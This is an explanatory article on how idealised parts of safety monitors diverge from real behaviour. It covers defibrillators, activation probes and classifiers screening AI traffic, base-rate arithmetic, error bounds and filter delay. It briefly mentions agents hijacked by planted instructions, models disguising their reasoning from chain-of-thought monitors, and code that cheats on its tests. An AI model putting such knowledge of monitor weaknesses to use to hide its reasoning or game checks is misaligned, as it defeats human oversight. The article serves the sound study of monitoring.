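# Idealised components in safety monitors and the gap between analysed and realised behaviour

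## What is a safety monitor, and what is assumed when one of its parts is called ideal?

A safety monitor is a component that observes a system and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when it classifies the system as unsafe. An implanted defibrillator contains one that checks the heart for lethal rhythms, and companies that run AI models use monitors to screen users' requests and the models' answers. Engineers usually study a monitor by proof, simulation or test before they rely on it. To keep the study tractable, they assume that some of its parts behave better, or more simply, than any real part does. This assumption is called an idealisation. The monitor's analysed behaviour is what the study finds, and its realised behaviour is what it does once built and running. The gap is the difference between the two, measured in a named quantity such as the rate of false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and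 colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, remark that the safety assumptions behind an evaluation are rarely explicit.

### From observation to action

In most monitors, sensors or software supply an observation, a filter removes parts of it or smooths it, a classifier turns the result into a score, and the monitor acts if the score passes a threshold.

The subcutaneous defibrillator lies under the skin of the chest and shocks the heart out of a lethal rhythm. Its observation is the voltage between a chosen pair of three sensing points, which are two electrodes and the device's own case. The T-wave, a slower electrical wave that follows each heartbeat, can be mistaken for a second beat, so a high-pass filter described in *Long‐term safety and efficacy of subcutaneous implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator* suppresses signals below 9 Hz. *A cluster of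 inappropriate shocks in a pediatric S-ICD patient* (Menexi, ElRefai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the device counts a beat when the voltage exceeds a sensitivity level, and averages four successive intervals between beats to get a heart rate. That rate is the score, and the device compares it with two thresholds. Above the higher one, the device shocks on rate alone. Between the two, it first compares the shape and width of the beats with the patient's normal rhythm.

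The patient in their report was a 16-year-old boy whose device had thresholds of 200 and 220 beats per minute. A common formula, 208 minus 0.7 times age, gives a maximum heart rate of about 197 at that age. During a panic attack his heart reached 200 with widened beats, and the device classified the rhythm as ventricular tachycardia and gave him 15 shocks while he was conscious. His doctors then raised the thresholds to 220 and 250. The same device had also ended a real cardiac arrest with a shock 19 seconds into the episode.

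A monitor of a language model can have the same structure. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer of its network it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. One of the simpler designs it compares multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to get a value $s_j$ for the $j$-th token, then uses a filter to smooth these values into a running average, $m_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}$. The request's score is the highest value this average reaches. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of just continuing to generate.

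Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model computes anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the system they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to such a classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had proposed a similar cascade. A false alarm at the first stage of such a system uses some extra computation, but the user is wrongly refused only if the second stage also makes a mistake.

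### Error rates, and a million requests a day

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. A common summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

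The workload of whoever answers the alarms depends heavily on how common harmful cases are, though none of these measures does. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless requests), so a reviewer reads about 111 false alarms for every true one. An error-free monitor would raise 100 alarms, all true. Other operating points on the same traffic give the following results.

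| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0% | 90 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% | 10 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% | 0 |

The pattern follows from one line of arithmetic. With $\pi$ for the harmful share of traffic, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

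$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{D}{F} = \frac{100}{999{,}900}\cdot\frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 0.009.$$

The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so perfecting it improves this ratio by only a ninth. The false-positive rate can be cut tenfold repeatedly, and each cut improves the ratio tenfold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) worked out an early version of the example for computer break-ins, assuming a million log records a day, 20 of which bear traces of an intrusion. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are true if the detector catches everything, and 58% if it catches only 70%. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are true, even with perfect detection.

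Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, hides the problem. The monitor with 90 true and 9,999 false alarms classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, while one that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% correctly. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about a model that reaches 99% accuracy and detects nothing.

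Measurements on real detectors agree with the arithmetic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents, which are language models that use software tools and that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in what they read. One detector had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. At its operating point, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms are true. On a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless sessions, the same rates would make 80% of alarms true. The eleven earlier evaluations they audited used test sets containing between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies.

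Operators often publish a different quantity, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that raises an alarm. When Cunningham and colleagues tried their system on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system flagged 0.05%. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, which is very low, but the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests got through or how many alarms were true. In the example, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 alarms a day, and since only 100 requests are harmful, at least 400 of those alarms would be false.

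### Three meanings of "ideal"

Writers on safety monitors use "ideal" to mean three different things: that a part makes no errors, that it does as well as possible with the information it receives, or that it computes its output exactly and without delay. For example, a probe can compute its output exactly and without delay but still flag the wrong requests.

A classifier can be the best possible without being error-free. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) split the error of a trained neural network into three parts: estimation error, which better training of the same network would have removed; approximation error, which a different kind of network would have removed; and Bayes error, which remains for every classifier because the same input can belong with more than one correct answer.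 A best-possible classifier still has the Bayes error, while an error-free one has none of the three, and they doubt that an error-free classifier exists for any real-world application. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "ideal monitor" for the best-possible kind, the one with the lowest expected error given what it can observe. In the paper's example, an autonomous plane must decide whether to land on a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor has only the camera's estimate of where the vehicles are, so even the ideal monitor will sometimes misjudge the risk.

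An analysis uses "ideal" in different senses for different parts, often without saying so. For the observation, it usually means free from error. Guerin and colleagues, for example, assume that the sensor input represents the true state of the world, to simplify their notation. Analyses treat filters the same way. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* states that the circuits of an implanted defibrillator amplify and filter the signal "to process only appropriate waveforms", which describes their aim. *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* reports that a real filter, the 9 Hz filter in the subcutaneous device, lowered the risk of false shocks by more than half in a study of 1,984 patients. This filter often switches itself off when the heart beats slowly for a long time or the signal is weak.

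Theoretical work tends to assume the best possible classifier. Calculations about alarms make the weaker assumption that the classifier errs at fixed rates, but this is also an idealisation. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, so its overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of the two. At a 2% attack rate, the share of its alarms that are true ranges from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on that mix alone. Wording also affects errors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that certain words triggered its probes in harmless contexts and that humour could lower the score of a request that deserved attention.

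Analysts mostly treat thresholds, arithmetic and actions as exact and immediate. They assign the threshold one number and assume that the error rates it produced in testing will hold, though these drift when the traffic changes. In the defibrillator, the threshold itself changes. Its sensitivity level for counting beats declines gradually after each beat, so a T-wave smaller than the beat before it can be counted as a beat. *Deep learning-based insights on T:R ratio behaviour during prolonged screening* explains that if the level were fixed, the T-wave would have to be as tall as that beat. In software, too, the computation can differ from its description. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a plain average over 16 tokens but run it with an exponentially weighted one, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

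### When idealising is legitimate

Every calculation about a monitor leaves something out, and an idealisation is harmless if the conclusion would still hold under a realistic departure from it. Axelsson, for example, assumed perfect detection and showed that false alarms would still overwhelm his detector. An assumption that favours the monitor strengthens a negative conclusion, because any real detector would do worse. The same assumption would have weakened an argument that the detector was good enough.

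An error-free reference is also useful for comparison, whether or not it could exist. Guerin and colleagues measure safety gain by comparing a monitored system with the same system unmonitored, and residual hazard by comparing it with a reference that never errs. They call the useful work lost because of the monitor the availability cost. If each harmful request that gets an answer counts as one unit of hazard and every alarm leads to a refusal, the example monitor has a daily safety gain of 90, a residual hazard of 10 and an availability cost of 9,999 refused harmless requests.

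Idealising a component causes trouble when a small departure from the ideal has a large effect. Treating a detection rate of 90% as 100% overlooks ten missed requests a day, which may be serious, but the error in the estimate is proportional to the error in the assumption. The effect is disproportionate for the false-positive rate. An analyst who rounds 0.1% down to zero will expect every alarm to be true, when about 92% of them will be false. The boy's defibrillator was also sensitive to small errors, because its threshold was only about three beats per minute above the highest rate the formula predicts for a healthy heart of his age.

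A good match between prediction and outcome does not prove that the idealised part was harmless. Engineers added an algorithm to a newer type of defibrillator, the extravascular type, to stop it from counting the small P-wave before each beat as a separate beat. Modelling on recorded episodes predicted 29% fewer false shocks. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* found that 7.1% of patients had a false shock within a year, against 9.8% in the earlier trial, a fall of 28%. But false shocks from P-waves, which the algorithm targets, fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, accounting for 0.6 of the 2.7 points. The study lists physicians' experience, the choice of patients, programming and better implant technique as probable contributors.

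The direction of a departure from the ideal matters as much as its size. Errors on both sides of the ideal partly cancel over many cases, but delays do not, because a real monitor can only act later than an instantaneous one. Designers can sometimes make a monitor err towards overestimating risk instead. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its estimate of the risk is never below that of the ideal monitor, whatever it observes. Such a monitor raises more false alarms, and whether it is safer depends on what an alarm triggers. In the boy's case, the pain and fear from each shock kept his heart racing, which triggered the next shock.

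## How well could the best possible monitor do with the information it is given?

If engineers know how many errors even the best possible monitor would make, they can tell whether a weak monitor needs a better design or better information. Skurka and colleagues formally define this ideal monitor for systems that change over time, such as the plane approaching a runway. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) bounds the accuracy that a simpler monitor, which approves or blocks, can reach.

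### The ideal monitor as a function of observations

Skurka and colleagues distinguish a system's path, the sequence of its true states, from its trace, the sequence of observations that the monitor receives. The risk $r(\pi)$ of a path $\pi$ is the probability that the system will violate its safety requirement within a fixed number of further steps. A monitor $M$ is any function that assigns each trace $\tau$ an estimate of the risk between 0 and 1. The ideal monitor $M^*$ is the function with the lowest expected loss, and the loss they use is the squared error of the estimate:

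$$M^* \in \arg\min_M \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau)\sum_\pi \Pr(\pi\mid\tau)\,\bigl(M(\tau)-r(\pi)\bigr)^2.$$

Each trace contributes its own term to this sum, so the best estimate for one trace does not depend on the others. For a single trace, the inner sum equals

$$\bigl(M(\tau)-\bar r(\tau)\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(r\mid\tau),$$

where $\bar r(\tau)$ is the average risk of the paths that could have produced the trace, weighted by how probable each is. The monitor can bring the squared difference to zero by reporting this average, so $M^*(\tau)=\bar r(\tau)$. It cannot change the variance, which is the loss that remains even for the ideal monitor.

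Suppose a plane's camera shows an empty runway, but in 5% of such cases it has missed a vehicle. The risk of a collision is 0.8 if there is a vehicle and zero otherwise. The ideal monitor reports a risk of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 every time. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, it raises no alarm in any of these landings, including the dangerous ones, and only a better camera or a lower threshold would change that.

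The ideal monitor also depends on the loss function. Given the same observations, a designer who penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates would get a different ideal monitor.

### Cautious monitors

Computing $M^*$ requires a correct probabilistic model of the system. Skurka and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which consists of the system's states, the probability of each transition between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. Designers usually have to estimate these probabilities, and a slightly wrong estimate can make the monitor report too little risk.

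A cautious monitor avoids this by never reporting less risk than the ideal one. Even a monitor that always reports a risk of 1 is cautious, so the aim is to find a cautious monitor as close as possible to the ideal. Skurka and colleagues replace each transition probability with an interval, which gives an interval hidden Markov model. Their monitor reports the highest risk for the trace under any ordinary model whose probabilities fit inside the intervals. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the true model is one of these, so the reported risk cannot be below the ideal monitor's estimate.

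They illustrate the method with a three-state system. It starts in $s_0$, which the monitor observes as blue. It then moves to $s_1$ with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to $s_2$ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The monitor observes both as orange, but only $s_2$ is unsafe, and the system never leaves it. If the system is in $s_1$, it stays there or returns to $s_0$, with probability 0.5 each. The monitor looks one step ahead, so the risk is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$.

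After blue and then orange, the risk is the probability that the system went to $s_2$. The cautious monitor takes the top of the interval and reports 0.3. A second orange raises the estimate, because a system in $s_1$ would have returned to blue half the time. If the system went to $s_2$ with probability 0.3, the risk after the second orange is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

| True probability of moving from $s_0$ to $s_2$ | Ideal estimate after blue, orange | Ideal estimate after blue, orange, orange |
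|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Cautious monitor, whatever the true value | 0.30 | 0.46 |

If the true probability is 0.2, the cautious monitor's expected squared error after blue and orange is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the ideal monitor. Most of the error is therefore unavoidable, and caution adds only 0.01. Caution can have a larger effect on alarms. At a threshold of 0.25, the cautious monitor raises an alarm and the ideal one does not, and 80% of those alarms are false.

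Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems whose true models they knew, so they could compute the ideal monitor for comparison. In a simulation of two robots that must not collide, they averaged error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The ideal monitor missed 76.1% of dangerous runs and raised false alarms on 17.0% of safe ones, while the interval monitor missed 70.6% and raised false alarms on 21.4%. These averages include high thresholds that nobody would choose, but they show that even the best possible monitor can be far from error-free.

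Another monitor used an ordinary hidden Markov model, with a single estimate for each probability. Its averages, 76.1% and 17.1%, were almost identical to the ideal monitor's because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but it underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces. Most of the underestimates were small. In a test with rarely visited states, however, the ordinary model assigned a low risk to some high-risk traces because it had too few examples of those states.

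The guarantee of caution holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs and prove that they converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, if the model has the right set of states. When they withheld some of the system's variables from the learner in a snakes-and-ladders simulation, the interval monitor missed more dangerous runs than the ideal one at some thresholds. On their largest simulations, every method they tried gave estimates far from the ideal.

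### A ceiling on accuracy

Xu studies an AI service that handles requests from several customers on shared machinery. A violation occurs when a reply contains another customer's data. The monitor reads one request and its reply, then approves or blocks. Xu measures the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate $D$ and the share of clean cases approved, $1-F$, where $F$ is the false-positive rate. A monitor that guesses scores 50%.

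The highest balanced accuracy a monitor can reach depends on how much its observations differ between clean and violating runs. Total-variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap, over all sets of observations, between the probability that a clean run produces an observation in the set and the probability that a violating run does. TV is 0 if both kinds of run produce every observation with the same probability, and 1 if no observation can come from both.

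Suppose the service quotes a delivery address to a customer whose home town appears in the request, and that leaked addresses tend to be further from that town.

| Address in the reply | Probability if clean | Probability if leaked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home town | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Neighbouring town | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Distant town, same country | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Abroad | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

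The largest gap is for the set of distant and foreign addresses, which has probability 0.8 under a leak and 0.2 in clean operation. The total variation (TV) distance is therefore 0.6.

Xu's bound can be derived in three steps. Let $B$ be the set of observations that a monitor blocks, $P_1$ the probabilities under a violation, and $P_0$ the probabilities in clean operation.

1. The detection rate is $P_1(B)$ and the false-positive rate is $P_0(B)$, so balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12\bigl[P_1(B)+1-P_0(B)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[P_1(B)-P_0(B)\bigr]$.
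2. By definition, no set of observations has a gap $P_1(B)-P_0(B)$ larger than TV. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$.
3. A monitor that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of monitors that do not, and its balanced accuracy is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the bound either.

A monitor reaches the bound by blocking exactly the observations that are more probable under a violation than without one. In the example, such a monitor blocks distant and foreign addresses and scores 80%. As Xu notes, the inequality is a classical result.

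Balanced accuracy weights clean and violating cases equally, however rare violations are, so a high ceiling does not guarantee a usable monitor. In the example, no kind of address is more than five times as probable under a leak as in clean operation, so the monitor's detection rate is at most five times its false-positive rate, whatever it blocks. If 100 in 1,000,000 requests leak, the monitor will raise at least about 2,000 false alarms for every true one, even though its balanced accuracy can reach 80%.

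### Dividing the shortfall

A real monitor usually falls below the ceiling. Xu divides its whole shortfall from 100% into three parts by considering the class of monitors that could be built with a given stock of background knowledge. Let $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ be the largest gap $P_1(B)-P_0(B)$ that any monitor in this class can achieve. Then, with $\mathrm{BA}$ for the balanced accuracy of the monitor in question,

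$$1-\mathrm{BA}=\underbrace{\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}-\mathrm{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

No monitor that receives the same observations can avoid the irreducible part. The knowledge part comes from relevant facts that the class of monitors lacks, and the utilisation part comes from this particular monitor's poor use of the facts it has.

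Suppose the monitor in the address example has no map, so it cannot tell a neighbouring town from a distant one. Together, these towns have probability 0.4 both under a leak and in clean operation, so they no longer help it detect leaks. The monitor now does best by blocking only foreign addresses, which gives a gap of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 between its detection and false-positive rates. This gap is $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$, and it allows a balanced accuracy of 70%. If the monitor also overlooks a quarter of the foreign addresses, its detection rate falls to 37.5% and its false-positive rate to 7.5%, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

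| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 0.5 − 0.6/2 | 0.20 | A more informative observation |
| Knowledge | (0.6 − 0.4)/2 | 0.10 | A map |
| Utilisation | 0.5 + 0.4/2 − 0.65 | 0.05 | Checking every foreign address |
| Total | 1 − 0.65 | 0.35 | |

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, arrive at a related division for monitors that read a language model's written reasoning and predict whether its output will have some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. Their best possible monitor predicts the model's output perfectly, in the sense of knowing the true probability of each output given the reasoning, and judges each output correctly. A real monitor may predict the output badly, which they call the information gap, or judge it badly,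 which they call elicitation error. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and prove that

$$\text{accuracy lost}\le\sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap}+\text{elicitation error})}.$$

This formula gives only a loose upper limit on the loss, whereas Xu's division adds up exactly. A combined divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 or more allows any loss. The formula still helps to identify a remedy. If a model disguises its reasoning, another model may be unable to predict the output from it, but a monitor that uses the same model to make the prediction has no information gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning.

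Neither division accounts for the computation needed to find the best answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and outputs can be computationally intractable.

### Language models measured against the ceiling

Xu tested language models as monitors on artificial exchanges in which TV was known exactly. The exchanges covered 40 domains, each a type of personal information with four interchangeable values. To make TV zero, Xu used a fair coin to decide which of two values belonged to the customer and which to someone else, so replies that leaked were statistically identical to clean ones. To raise TV, Xu made a chosen share of the leaks show the wrong type of value, such as the blood group "O+" as a delivery address. TV equals that share.

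At a TV of zero, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor can do there. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that looked up whether the value belonged to the requested type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. A monitor needs only a general idea of what an address looks like to reject a blood group, so Xu attributes the whole average shortfall of 39.1 points to utilisation.

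For comparison, Xu ran a version in which leaks differed from clean replies only in showing a particular value of the correct type. TV was again 1, but only the design of the test distinguished that value from the others. The models scored 49.8%, and here they fell short because they did not know which value marked a leak.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the requested field. Among the seven models tested both with and without it, average balanced accuracy at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. At a TV of zero, where no instruction can help, the average stayed near 50%.

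The original prompt told the models to act as a privacy monitor for a service with several customers and asked only whether a session was safe to release. A model could reasonably treat a blood group in place of an address as a nonsensical answer rather than evidence of a leak, so the 60.9% partly reflects the prompt's wording. Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not a lack of capability. The effect of the instruction supports this, but 16.2 points remained unexplained. The finding that more capable models did not do better is weak evidence, because comparing nine models can detect only a large effect.

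The study is a single-author preprint. Its strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer at the frontier, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models, although the bound does not depend on which model serves as the monitor.

Applying the bound outside a constructed test is harder, because nobody knows the TV of real traffic. Xu at first misjudged it even in the test. In an earlier version with handwritten values, two language-model judges certified that single replies gave no clue to a leak in any of the 40 domains. A statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this overturned three of the paper's findings. On real traffic, a monitor's results can show that TV is at least $D-F$, but a poor result does not show that TV is low, because the monitor may be failing to use information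 that the traffic contains.

### Changing what the monitor receives

If most of the monitor's error is irreducible, it needs a more informative observation. For leaks between customers, the operator can run the same request again with the other customers' data changed. If the value in the reply changes, the reply depended on their data. In the test where single replies had a TV of zero, Xu found that models averaged 90.0% when given a second run and a rule for comparing the two, and 65.8% when given the second run without the rule. When asked to imagine the second run and apply the rule, they averaged 50.4%, and the value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

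More runs help further, and Xu could predict by how much. Each run draws the other customer's value from four possibilities, and the leak stays hidden only if all $k$ runs draw the same one, with probability $4^{1-k}$. With no false alarms, balanced accuracy should be $1-\tfrac12\cdot4^{1-k}$. The measured results were within one point of this when the models compared only the requested value.

| Balanced accuracy | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
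|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Measured, comparing the requested value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Measured, blocking on any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

The service in this test reworded its replies from run to run, so a rule that blocks on any difference should block everything and score 50%. The rule scored higher because six of the seven models compared the values instead of applying the rule literally. The seventh applied it literally and scored 55% with two runs and 54% with eight.

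A monitor that compares only the requested value can miss a leak elsewhere in the reply. Xu tested this by adding a second detail, mentioned in passing, that could also leak.

| What the monitor compares | Detected leaks in the requested value | Detected leaks in the other detail | False-positive rate, predicted | False-positive rate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested value only (narrow) | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
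| Whole reply (broad) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 75.7% |

The broad comparison raised fewer false alarms than predicted, again because some models did not apply "any difference" literally. One of them, GPT-4o, had a false-positive rate of 6% but caught only 40% of the leaks in the other detail.

The predictions come from a formula for replies that contain several details. Suppose that each detail varies harmlessly between runs with probability $q$, independently of the others, and that a leak is equally likely to affect any of the $m$ details. A monitor that compares $s$ of them raises no false alarm only if all $s$ stay the same, which has probability $(1-q)^s$. Its balanced accuracy is

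$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{s}{m}(1-q)^s\right).$$

With ten details and a 10% chance of harmless variation in each, comparing all ten gives a balanced accuracy of 67%, and no smaller selection does better. With twenty details, the best selection still contains about ten, and balanced accuracy falls to 59%. If the operator can reduce the chance of harmless variation to 1%, for example by comparing each detail's meaning rather than its wording, comparing all ten details gives 95%.

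## Why can no real filter match the ideal one, and what does a monitor lose by it?

A monitor's filter removes noise, but it can also remove or delay information that would have revealed a danger. An analysis that assumes an ideal filter does not account for this. Activation probes have almost the same problem when they reduce thousands of token scores to one.

### The ideal low-pass filter

Slow changes in a signal correspond to low frequencies and fast changes to high ones. An ideal low-pass filter passes every frequency below a chosen cut-off unchanged, blocks every frequency above it, and adds no delay.

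A digital filter computes each output $y[n]$ by multiplying samples $x$ of the signal by fixed coefficients $h$ and adding the results:

$$y[n]=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}h[k]\,x[n-k].$$

Engineers call the list of coefficients the impulse response, because it is the output when the input is a single 1 among zeros. If the cut-off is $F_c$, as a fraction of the sampling rate, an inverse Fourier transform gives the coefficients of the ideal filter:

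$$h[k]=\int_{-F_c}^{F_c}e^{2\pi i f k}\,df=\frac{\sin(2\pi F_c k)}{\pi k},\qquad h[0]=2F_c.$$

This is a sinc function, with a peak at $k=0$ and ripples on both sides that shrink but never end. When $k$ is negative, the filter needs the sample $x[n-k]$, which comes after $x[n]$, so computing even one output would require the signal's entire past and future. The sharp cut-off causes this. The University of Newcastle upon Tyne's *Design of FIR Filters* describes a general conflict between limiting a filter to a band of frequencies and limiting it in time.

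Engineers who test a monitor on recordings can centre a filter on each sample and see no delay, because the recording already contains the samples that follow. When the same filter runs live, its output comes only after those samples arrive.

### The cost of a filter that can run

To get a usable filter, a designer keeps only the $2M+1$ coefficients around the peak and waits $M$ samples for the "future" values to arrive, so the output is $M$ samples late. Unlike the ideal filter, this one has a transition band of partly passed frequencies between those it passes and those it blocks. It also slightly distorts the frequencies it should pass (ripple) and lets through a little of those it should block (leakage).

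A longer filter has a narrower transition band, but if the coefficients stop abruptly, the largest ripples keep their height however long the filter is. *Windowed-Sinc Filters* puts the resulting leakage at 8.9% of the original amplitude. The usual remedy is to multiply the coefficients by a window, a curve that tapers towards the ends. The Hamming window, for example, is

$$w[k]=0.54+0.46\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{M}\right),\qquad -M\le k\le M.$$

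It reduces leakage to about 0.2%, but it widens the transition band of a filter with $N$ coefficients from $0.9/N$ to $3.3/N$ of the sampling rate.

Suppose a monitor samples a sensor 100 times a second and needs a transition band of 1 Hz, which is 0.01 of the sampling rate. With a Hamming window, the filter needs $N=3.3/0.01=330$ coefficients, or 331 after rounding up to an odd number. Then $M=165$, and the delay is 165 samples, or 1.65 seconds. *Fixed Window Functions* (Mitra, 2001) gives a slightly different formula for the same window, which leads to 333 coefficients and a delay of 1.66 seconds.

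| Window | Leakage | Transition band | Coefficients needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 0.9/N | 91 | 0.45 s |
| Hamming | 0.2% | 3.3/N | 331 | 1.65 s |
| Blackman | 0.02% | 5.5/N | 551 | 2.75 s |

Faster sampling does not shorten the delay. The samples are closer together, but a 1 Hz transition band becomes a smaller fraction of the sampling rate and needs proportionally more coefficients. With a Hamming window, the delay in seconds is about 1.65 divided by the width of the transition band in hertz, at any sampling rate. A worked example in *Design of FIR Filters* has a sampling rate of 10,000 Hz and needs 165 coefficients, which delay the signal by only 8.2 milliseconds because the transition band is 200 Hz wide.

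Better design methods can reduce the delay. In another of the university's examples, an optimisation method needs 39 coefficients where a window method needs 55, which cuts the delay from 27 samples to 19. It needs fewer because it allows more ripple in the frequencies the filter passes than in those it blocks. Designers can also shorten the delay by using asymmetric coefficients that give more weight to recent samples, but the filter then delays different frequencies by different amounts, which distorts the signal's shape. McClellan and Schafer (2016) tell their students that they "can't have it all", meaning a narrow transition band, small ripples and few coefficients together.

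### A short dangerous event

Suppose the monitor with the 331-coefficient filter tracks the pressure in a tank. The filter's cut-off is 2 Hz, and the monitor raises an alarm when the filtered pressure is more than 5 units above normal.

If the pressure suddenly rises by 10 units and stays there, an ideal filter's output passes 5 immediately, but the real filter's output takes 1.65 seconds to pass 5. If the tank can burst within a second of the rise, the real alarm comes too late, even though the analysis predicts one in time. Any safety guarantee that assumes an immediate response therefore fails.

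If the pressure rises by 10 units for a tenth of a second, the filtered pressure peaks at 3.9 and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor would miss this event with an ideal filter too, because such a short pulse consists largely of frequencies above 2 Hz. An analyst would predict an alarm only by assuming that the filter removes noise and leaves every dangerous event intact. At this cut-off, an event of 10 units must last about 0.13 seconds to reach the threshold.

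Filters with a sharp cut-off also ring, meaning their output overshoots after a sudden change and then oscillates. A harmless rise of 4.7 units would briefly appear as 5.1 and cause a false alarm. The ideal filter would overshoot by about the same amount.

Widening the transition band to 3 Hz reduces the delay to 0.55 seconds but lets through more of the noise just above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would preserve shorter events but also let in more noise. The right choice depends on how long a dangerous event lasts and how quickly the monitor must respond.

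### Pooling as filtering

A probe that gives each token a score has to combine the scores into one for the whole text, which is called pooling. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, two common rules are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j,$$

$$\text{maximum of rolling means}=\max_{t\ge w}\;\frac1w\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}s_j.$$

Another is the highest value of the running average $m_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, the exponential moving average that the simple Gemini probe uses with $\alpha=0.5$.

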